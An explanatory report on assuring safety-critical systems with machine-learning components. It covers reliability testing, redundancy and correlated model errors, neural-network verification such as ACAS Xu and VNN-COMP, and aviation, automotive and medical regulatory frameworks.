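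Splitting a system also lets a developer reuse some test results after an update. Any change to the model in Design A calls for 3,000 new full runs. If the hospital replaces the dose calculator in Design B, the extractor's test results still hold because the extractor comes earlier in the chain. But replacing the extractor changes the inputs of every component after it, so their old tests may no longer match what they receive.

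Proof could also reduce testing. If engineers can prove that the dose calculator is correct for every permitted input, they don't need to test it statistically. The extractor would still need 3,000 tests, because it could account for all of the chain's failures.

All of these savings depend on the chain having no emergent failures. If the extractor lists drugs by brand name and the interaction checker recognises only generic names, no number of separate component tests can put a limit on the rate of the resulting errors. If the tester adds 300 full runs and sees no failures, the rate of wrong orders from all causes is below one in 100. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 full runs without a failure, which would have been enough without any component tests. To use fewer runs, engineers need other evidence that the components work together correctly. Littlewood and Strigini warn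 that calculating a system's reliability from its parts isn't good evidence of this, because the calculation usually relies on a model taken from the design and so leaves out whatever the designers overlooked.

### Adding components that back each other up

A chain of components fails if any one of them fails. Engineers can reduce the failure rate by adding redundant components, so that the system fails only if several fail at once.

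Suppose the hospital uses a primary model to write each order, a checker to accept or reject it, and a fallback model to write a replacement if the checker rejects it. (Mobileye has a similar design for cars, which Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, call Primary-Guardian-Fallback.) The system issues a wrong order in these cases:

- The primary is wrong and the checker accepts its order.
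- The primary is wrong, the checker rejects its order, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the checker rejects its order and the fallback is wrong.

The system fails only if at least two of the three components fail. If each fails independently with probability e, the system fails with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 3e² when e is small. If each component fails once in 1,000 uses, the system fails about three times in a million. As in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument, independence reduces the testing needed to show this from a million full runs to about 3,000 tests of each component.

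Common-cause failures would spoil this calculation. All three components might share a base model, misread the same abbreviation or rely on the same outdated drug list. Suppose a share b of each component's failures have a cause that makes all three fail together. The system's failure rate is then about

be + 3(1 − b)²e²

The table gives the results for components that each fail once in 1,000 uses.

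| Share of failures with a common cause | System failure rate | Compared with independent failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 334,000 | |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 77,000 | 4 times as high |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 9,800 | 34 times as high |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 2,000 | 167 times as high |

Common causes account for half of all system failures once b reaches about 3e, which here is only 0.3 per cent. This threshold falls as components become more reliable. If each component fails once in a million uses, common causes produce most system failures once they account for more than about three in every million of a component's failures.

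Tests can still limit a system's failure rate without the assumption that its components fail independently. Under Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, 3,000 failure-free tests of each component show that a system that fails only when at least two of its three components fail will do so less than once in 2,000 uses, even if the components are identical. This is twice as good as the limit for a chain with the same tests, but far weaker than the figure of one in 334,000, which depends on assuming independence.

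### Can testing show that failures are independent?

Testing can show that components fail together too often, but it's much harder to show that they don't. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If the true rate were once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as high, a year of testing would still probably show no joint failures, and the tester might take this as support for independence.

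At higher failure rates, experiments can settle whether separately written programs fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported testing 27 programs, written separately to do the same job, on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the programs failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs with that failure rate would fail together on about one input in two million. Joint failures were far more common than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed this, although there was some debate about the credibility of such experiments.

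Programmers who work separately can make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that failures would coincide even if they didn't, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one set of notes in 100 is hard to read, and each of the hospital's three components fails on one in ten of these and never on the rest. Each component still fails once in 1,000 uses. Even if the components fail independently on hard notes, two or more will fail together about once in 3,600 uses, over 90 times as often as the 3e² formula predicts.

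Redundancy can still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using several different versions makes a system more reliable than using one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, say the difficulty is in showing that diversity helps in a particular case and estimating by how much.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

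The hospital could reduce common causes in its system by buying the primary, checker and fallback from different companies, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models using results from two public leaderboards and a set of résumés. On the leaderboards, they measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models from Meta matched 97 per cent of the time on one leaderboard. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

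They also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. If this holds for the hospital's components, upgrading to more accurate models would lower e but raise b, which would cancel some of the expected benefit.

Newer measurements also show that models' errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The vote included weaker models, so correlation isn't the only reason it did worse than the best one. But if 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

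*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, a correlation of 0.77 makes averaging their forecasts about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

None of these experiments tested a primary model with a checker. Checking an order is a different task from writing one, so the model and the checker might fail on different inputs, especially if the checker is ordinary code with its own drug database. But a hospital that uses a second language model as the checker shouldn't assume that its failures will be independent of the first model's just because it comes from a different supplier.

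When the target is modest, the hospital can measure how often the checker accepts the primary's wrong orders. Suppose the primary gets one order in 100 wrong, so 3,000 runs produce about 30 wrong orders. If the checker catches all 30, then by the rule of three it misses at most about one wrong order in ten, so at most about one order in 1,000 is both wrong and accepted. This test doesn't assume that the two components fail independently, but it takes 3,000 full runs, as many as testing the primary and checker together as a single system. The hospital can use fewer runs if it already has a collection of the primary's wrong orders, perhaps from an earlier trial. It could also plant errors, which takes less effort, but these may be easier to catch than the primary's real mistakes.

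## What can be proved about a neural network?

A component that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried. A proof can rule this out for properties that somebody has written down. Engineers can prove that ordinary code such as the dose calculator follows its rules, and researchers have developed similar methods for neural networks, the kind of learned model behind most current AI.

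A *neural-network verifier* is a program that checks whether a trained network's output has a specified property for every input in a given set. It searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on this counterexample to reproduce the failure. If it proves that there is none, the property holds for every input in the set, however rare. It may also run out of time without an answer.

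Unlike a test result, a proof doesn't depend on the operational profile, but it covers only the chosen inputs and the chosen property.

### Bounds and cases

A neural network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. A very common choice is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a tiny network with two such units:

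y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose a and b can be anything between 0 and 1, and an engineer needs to know that y never exceeds 1.

The simplest method, *bound propagation*, calculates a range for each unit in turn, from input to output. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that a − b and b − a can't both be positive.

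*Case splitting* recovers this fact. If a is at least as large as b, the second unit outputs 0 and y is a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and y is b − a, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

Better bounds can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. For any x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. If the verifier uses this sloping line instead of a fixed range, y is at most (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2, which simplifies to 1. In larger networks, such lines usually don't give exact bounds, so the leading verifiers calculate bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Researchers call this *branch and bound*.

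Splitting can take a very large amount of computation. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many of these combinations are impossible, though. In the tiny network, fixing the state of one unit also fixes the state of the other.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had the best-known early success with *Reluplex*. They proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but they built a verifier fast enough for a network with a practical use. It lets ReLUs temporarily have inconsistent inputs and outputs, and repairs them as it searches. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repeated repairs. Splitting about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to settle the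 rest.

The test case was an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had been looking up the best advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that took up less than three megabytes. Each network covered one combination of the previous advice and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft would reach the same height.

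Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The table shows seven of them, with the total running time for all the networks that gave the stated result.

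| Situation | Required output | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
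| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for the one network tested | 50 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample | 11 hours |

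The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, which failed on 35 of 36 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the intruder was distant and much slower. The developers accepted this behaviour because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. So a failed proof can also mean that the requirement was wrong.

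These proofs give a kind of assurance that simulation can't. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every one had gone well, we could only have concluded, by the rule of three, that the failure rate was below one in 500,000.

But some of the properties cover only a small range of inputs. The first row of the table applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, which puts them less than a second from collision. The proof does not cover the advice at 3,000 feet. Larger sets of inputs take longer to check. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to a given input could change a network's advice. For one input, ruling this out took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

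Proving these properties does not prove that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other, which also depends on how the aircraft move. The verifier also used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the errors small, so its "proved" results were not fully guaranteed.

### What verifiers can handle now

ACAS Xu has since become one of the easier tests for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from an annual competition between verifiers. Its ACAS Xu set has 186 queries, each on one property of one network, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Three verifiers solved all of them, proving that the property held in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took between one and three seconds on each of the first 45 queries.

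The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 per cent. The table gives its results on six sets. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Network's task | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
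| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Classifying small photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Classifying very small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Classifying very small photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

The winner did worst on some of the smallest networks, so the difficulty of verification doesn't depend on size alone. *Transformers*, the networks used in language models, contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The queries also differ. Some of the VGGNet-16 queries change a single pixel, while the transformer set excludes every query that a basic method could easily prove. These percentages therefore compare tools on one set of queries, but they are a poor guide to how hard a new network would be to verify.

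Developers can train a network in a way that makes proofs about it easier, but accuracy tends to fall as the required robustness grows. One set of problems in the competition comes from image classifiers trained this way. One classifier, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in every colour value, was right on 84 per cent of ordinary test images, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed right under such changes on 66 per cent. Another with the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, was right on 57 per cent, and the proof succeeded for those larger changes on 35 per cent.

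Verifiers have bugs too. In the competition's main track, five tools gave ten or more answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955 such answers, and its developer blamed a late bug for the invalid counterexamples. On the transformer set, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, far more than the winner, but the set's designers warn that the set may not expose false proofs. The competition includes some queries with known answers to catch such errors, and Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a safety case that relies on a verifier also needs evidence that the verifier's results are correct.

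Rounding also remains a problem because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running it rounds numbers. An input very close to the limit can satisfy a property on one machine and break it on another.

### Perception has no formula

Faster tools and smaller networks reduce the computation needed for a proof, but somebody must still write the property as a formula about the network's inputs and outputs.

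For the model that finds a runway in a camera image, an engineer can specify that the answer should stay the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. This property is called *local robustness*, and a verifier may be able to prove it for a given photograph. But if the model has mistaken a motorway for a runway, the proof shows only that it would make the same mistake on nearly identical photographs. Proving that the model is right would require a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a runway, and nobody can write such a formula for runways or pedestrians.

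The changes that verifiers can handle are also tiny compared with those a camera encounters in use. One set of queries in VNN-COMP tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves, which is more realistic than changing pixels independently. Several tools solved 99 of the 100 queries, but the set's example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre and a quarter of a thousandth of a degree.

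Some researchers get around the missing formula with a second network that generates images. In one VNN-COMP set, the generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and generates a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. Engineers can then join the two networks and state the property in terms of distance. For example, if the generator receives 20 metres, the estimate should be close to 20 metres. The joined network also has only five inputs, which makes the search easier. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If it never generates foggy scenes, or shows vehicles at slightly wrong distances, the proof may not apply to a real camera, and showing that the generator is realistic enough is another perception problem.

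Formulas are easier to write when a network works with measured quantities. For the aircraft-parts estimator, the aerospace company Collins specified properties such as the range the estimate should fall in for given sensor readings. Another network in the competition predicts settings for an electricity grid, and its properties come from physical limits on voltages and power flows. Such properties usually specify only part of the correct behavior. An estimate can fall in the right range and still be wrong, but proving that it stays in range lets engineers rule out some of the worst errors.

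The hospital's components divide in the same way. If a developer replaced the dose calculator with a small network, a verifier could perhaps prove that the dose never exceeds a set number of milligrams per kilogram. The fact extractor's job is also narrow, but no formula defines whether its list omits anything relevant from a doctor's free text.

### Where proof stops being useful

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that formal methods can verify networks with few inputs, but not the much larger networks that self-driving cars use for perception, which also lack formal specifications. In their longer report, they add that robustness guarantees have not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector. Their more important objection is that robustness is the wrong goal, because a car needs accurate perception.

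Their point about scale is becoming weaker. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 queries about an object detector, though the detector's designers had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one and used images only 52 pixels wide. Their point about accuracy still holds, because these queries were again about robustness, in this case whether at least one of the detector's boxes would keep identifying the same object after small changes to the image.

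Bloomfield and Rushby would rather apply proof to conventional software that guards the learned component. This works well if the guard can get the information it needs without machine learning. For example, a conventional navigation system can detect when a drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system can then take over. A guard for a self-driving car can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit any known pedestrian, and engineers can verify this check. But if the list of pedestrians comes from a learned detector that has missed one, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that would hit that pedestrian, even though the guard meets its specification.

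Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Their co-author Taylor Johnson develops verifiers and helped write the VNN-COMP report, so the criticism comes partly from within the field. They point out that safety requirements concern objects and distances, not pixels. They propose that learned perception should produce an explicit description of the scene, and that engineers should concentrate proof on the parts that use this description. They concede that the perception component's errors will carry over into the description.

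### Proofs about language models

Language models combine both difficulties. The VNN-COMP transformers that classify very small photographs have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because their designers kept them small to make verification easier. The set with generated pictures of vehicles also includes transformers. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters but take only five inputs. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 14 times as large as any of these networks and takes far more inputs. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper that Ladner and colleagues cite, works towards methods for large GPT models, but Zheng and colleagues still describe severe problems of scale and specification when engineers try to verify large general models directly. Certificates that bound the chance of off-topic output avoid part of the problem because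 they don't require anyone to specify a correct answer.

safeNLP is the closest thing to a language task in the competition. It covers two tasks that a chatbot might need to do reliably, recognising when a user asks whether it is human and recognising medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. To build a verification problem, the designers took a sentence, produced variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, converted the variants into numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The verifier has to show that the small network gives the right class for every point in the box.

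The two leading tools solved all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers, so a new rephrasing of the same question could land outside the box and get the wrong class. A counterexample is a point in the box, and it may not matter because there may be no sentence that produces it. The proofs are a useful guarantee about a narrow component, but they are much weaker than a proof that the chatbot will always recognise the question.

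Engineers can avoid verifying a language model if they can verify what it produces. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this for formal outputs such as designs and program code. A model writes a program, and a separate tool tries to prove it correct. If the proof fails, the model gets the counterexample and revises the program. The hospital could produce its dose calculator this way if it had a precise statement of the dosing rules. The model's size and generality would not matter, because the proof would be about the program.

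## What do safety regulators and standards ask for?

Regulators have to decide whether a learned component, such as a camera-based detector, can enter service even though nobody can prove it correct or test it for a billion hours. In aviation, road transport and medicine, they broadly ask the developer to state what the component is for and the conditions in which it should work, then to collect evidence at each stage of development that it does that job in those conditions.

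Aviation has the most detailed scheme for learned components, although EASA is still writing it.

### Europe's aviation rules in late 2026

EASA published its 2024 guidance, Issue 02 of a concept paper, to give developers early notice of what it is likely to expect, and warns that following the guidance does not guarantee approval. EASA grades systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can decide or act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

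EASA is proposing its formal rules in two steps. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with general requirements on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal will adapt these requirements to particular parts of aviation, such as aerodromes. EASA planned to publish it in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA had not yet published the second proposal or responded to the comments on the first.

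| Document | Status in September 2026 | AI techniques | Levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance (March 2024) | Machine learning, including deep learning | 1 and 2 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March, responses awaited | Supervised and unsupervised machine learning | 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published in June, comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds 3 |
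| Second rule proposal | Still to come | Will apply the general framework to separate parts of aviation | |

EASA classes large language models as hybrid AI, meaning a mixture of techniques. Issue 02 leaves them to later issues, and NPA 2025-07 leaves generative AI to a future extension. EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as completing the technical scope of its AI roadmap, which includes language models, but it is guidance and not yet final. The developer of a runway detector therefore already has a fairly full list of objectives, but the proposed rules contain no equivalent for a cockpit assistant built on a language model.

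### One detector from specification to flight test

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked through some of these objectives with a real component, a person detector for air taxis (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). As the aircraft approaches its landing pad, a neural network searches images from a downward-facing camera for people. If it finds anyone, the aircraft should not land.

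The developer first has to describe the intended function and divide the work between the system and its users. In the DLR design, the pilot sees the camera image with boxes around the people and decides what to do, which makes this a Level 1 system. Torens and colleagues point out that the level depends on the system's design. The same network could instead abort landings automatically, with or without letting the pilot override it.

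The developer then assesses what each kind of error could cause. If the detector reports a person who isn't there, the aircraft can wait or land elsewhere, which is safe as long as it has somewhere else to go. If the detector misses a person, the aircraft may land on them.

The next step is to set the operating conditions, first for the aircraft and then for the component. Torens and colleagues used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi and chose these limits:

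| Condition | Aircraft | Person detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Place | One airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

The detector's limits are based on the available training images and on engineering judgement. From higher altitudes, people cover fewer pixels, and at higher speeds the images blur. The lower limit is 20 metres, and every landing takes the aircraft below it. The detector can therefore help the pilot decide whether to begin the final descent, but something else has to detect anyone who walks onto the pad after the descent begins.

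EASA also expects written quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, which must cover completeness, representativeness and origin. The DLR team trained a small version of YOLOv7, a widely used object detector, on a public set of aerial images and pictures from its own earlier flights.

For verification, EASA requires test data that cover the whole ODD. The team made 12 new flights, all but the first with mannequins on the ground. They took 6,993 images and labelled a random 587 by hand. They measured *precision*, the share of reported people who were there, and *recall*, the share of people in the images whom the detector found.

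Integration adds monitors and a switch around the network. One monitor checks height, speed, camera angle and position, and another checks whether the image resembles the training images. If either raises an alarm, the switch marks the detector's output as untrustworthy and the pilot gets a warning. Even the height check needed some engineering, because satellite navigation doesn't measure height above the ground. The monitor had to use a stored map to find the terrain height and subtract it from the satellite altitude.

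Across all the labelled images, the detector's precision was 0.74 and its recall was 0.51. When Torens and colleagues kept only the images taken within the detector's limits on height, speed and camera angle, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

This is good evidence that the limits are in useful places. The size of the improvement is less informative, because the team deliberately broke the limits on six of the 12 flights, and a different mix of flights would have given a different overall score. The team also sorted the images after the flights and had not connected the monitors to the autopilot. Even inside its ODD, the detector missed about one person in eight in any single image.

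On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a stand-in for contrast) hardly changed, but the number of edges in the image fell sharply, scoring at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. A monitor could easily catch this fault, but only if its designers had thought to measure edges. They also have to choose how unusual an image must be before the monitor rejects it. A stricter setting should make the accepted results more accurate, but it leaves the pilot without the detector more often.

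### Why a narrow component can have billions of conditions

An ODD with four limits is harder to test than it looks, because other conditions also affect a camera, including the sun's position, haze, the colour of the ground and people's clothing. If engineers list ten such conditions and divide each into ten bands, there are ten billion combinations. At one test per second, trying each combination once would take about 317 years.

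Engineers can avoid some of this work if they understand the physics. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The DLR team divided the system's five inputs into 100 bands for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time until closest approach and nine for the previous advice, which gives 55,296,000 combinations.

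They first fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which reduced the total to 192,000 combinations. They then removed combinations that could not lead to a near miss, which they counted as anything within 100 feet. For example, if the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, the gap between them can close by at most 320 feet in six seconds, so at six seconds the team could leave out every gap above 420 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

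Stefani and colleagues checked the remaining combinations against 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.6 per cent. Those simulations weren't meant to cover the ODD, but the result shows that a large dataset can cover little of it. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

The physical argument about altitude is convincing, but it removed far fewer combinations than the first step, which removed 99.7 per cent of them. Stefani and colleagues ignore the previous advice because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft, but it can affect what the system recommends. In the ACAS Xu prototype that Katz and colleagues verified, the previous advice determined which of the 45 networks gave the next advice, so a test with one kind of previous advice left the networks for the other kinds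 untested. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable, because a wrong instruction could turn one of them back towards the other.

Covering a combination is also weak evidence of safety. One simulation in a band counts as coverage, even if the system gives bad advice during that simulation, so Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. By the rule of three, one success gives almost no information about the failure rate within that band.

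EASA also wants test data to be representative, meaning that conditions occur in the proportions the ODD prescribes. It suggests standard statistical tests for this but sets no pass mark. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, found one of these, the chi-squared test, unsuitable for their large data sets. (With enough data, such a test will reject even tiny and harmless differences.) One of the measures they use instead is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

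D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the proportion of cases that should fall in band x, and Q(x) is the proportion that do. D is zero when the two match exactly. Stefani and colleagues propose rating a D below 0.05 as excellent, from 0.05 to 0.15 as good, and 0.5 or more as a failure.

A data set can score well even if it misses a condition entirely. Suppose one flight in 100 should take place at dusk, but the data contain no dusk flights. The method gives empty bands a floor value of one in a million to keep the result finite, so D comes to about 0.08, which counts as good. The completeness check would find the missing dusk flights, so developers need both checks. But the two conflict, because filling rare combinations makes the data less representative, while a representative data set of any practical size leaves many rare combinations empty.

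### When engineers can't list the conditions

VerticalCAS receives measured quantities, so its engineers know which variables to divide into bands, but engineers of systems that use cameras may not. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operational domain. The limits that make sense for an aircraft, such as "good weather", also don't always match the limits of the data its network learned from.

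One response is to define the ODD through the data themselves. Kaakai (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, proposes classifying the data a component could meet in operation and using the classes to write its requirements. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go further and calculate the boundary automatically. Each recorded condition gets a score function that is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines its scores α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on into a single value:

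α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If condition x scores 0.6 and 0.5 against two recorded conditions and 0 against the rest, its combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Condition x counts as inside the ODD if this value reaches a threshold that engineers set using held-out data.

This method captures relationships between conditions that an expert might not write down, such as how landing speed depends on the weather. But the boundary it produces reflects the conditions in which the developer collected data, which may not be the ones customers want to fly in. If the data contain no rain, a monitor using this boundary should treat rain as outside the ODD, which is safe but makes the product unusable in rain. Someone must also still choose the variables, and the method can't detect differences in anything nobody recorded.

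### Road vehicles

Car engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Published in 2022, it covers the *safety of the intended functionality*. For example, a pedestrian detector might miss someone against a low sun even though every part is working as designed, because the design isn't good enough for that situation. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software bug.

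Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or by narrowing its operational design domain (ODD), for example by excluding driving into a low sun. They must search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A coverage grid helps only partly with this search, because it can include only conditions that somebody has already named.

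ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for AI components, data collection and checking, the safety argument, and monitoring after release. Its basic sequence is close to EASA's, but a carmaker has to apply it to public roads, where it can't control who else is there. An air-taxi company can fence people out of its landing pad, which makes a bounded ODD much more believable.

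### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from a device's *intended use*, which is what the manufacturer says it is for. Software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, for example, needs evidence that it works for that purpose in the relevant patients. Doctors may use it for something else, but the FDA's authorisation doesn't show that it works for that other use.

The FDA can also review changes to a model in advance. Normally, a significant change to a device requires a new submission. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the intended use stays the same. For example, a company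 could agree to retrain its bleeding detector on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it finds at least as many bleeds as the old one on a fixed test set.

This fits a narrow model well, because the manufacturer controls the training and can say what will improve. If a medical product relies on another company's language model, that company may update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The manufacturer would need to keep using a fixed version or retest the product whenever the supplier changes the model.

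The FDA has discussed generative AI mostly within this existing framework. In November 2024 its Digital Health Advisory Committee considered how to evaluate and monitor generative devices in general, and in November 2025 it considered their use in mental health. By the second meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but no generative one for mental health. A chatbot for people with depression, for example, is difficult to evaluate because the manufacturer can state its intended use in a sentence but users can type anything, including that they plan to harm themselves.

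### Turning evidence into an argument

A developer can complete every stage of these processes without explaining why the results are good enough. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) addresses this for a single learned component and produces one part of a safety case. Habli and colleagues say it focuses mainly on justifying the component's data sets and the safety requirements and measures it has to meet.

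AMLAS has six stages. Engineers first establish the component's role in the system, then turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model. They specify and collect the data, train the model, verify it and integrate it into the system. At each stage they record the evidence and the reasoning that connects it to a safety claim. The people who train the model should not see the verification data, because they could then tune the model to pass.

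The second stage sets the limit against which a measured error rate is judged. Suppose, for the DLR detector, that a person is on the pad in one landing in 1,000, and that the operator will accept landing on someone at most once in a million landings. The system can then miss at most one person in 1,000. The detector missed about 130 in 1,000 in single images, so one image is not enough. Four images would be enough if the detector's errors in them were independent, since 0.13⁴ is about 0.0003, and at 15 images per second this would take about a quarter of a second. But successive images show the same person in the same light, so a detector that misses the person once will probably miss them again. Under AMLAS, the engineers would have to state the assumption of independence in the argument and provide evidence for it, or change the requirement or the design.

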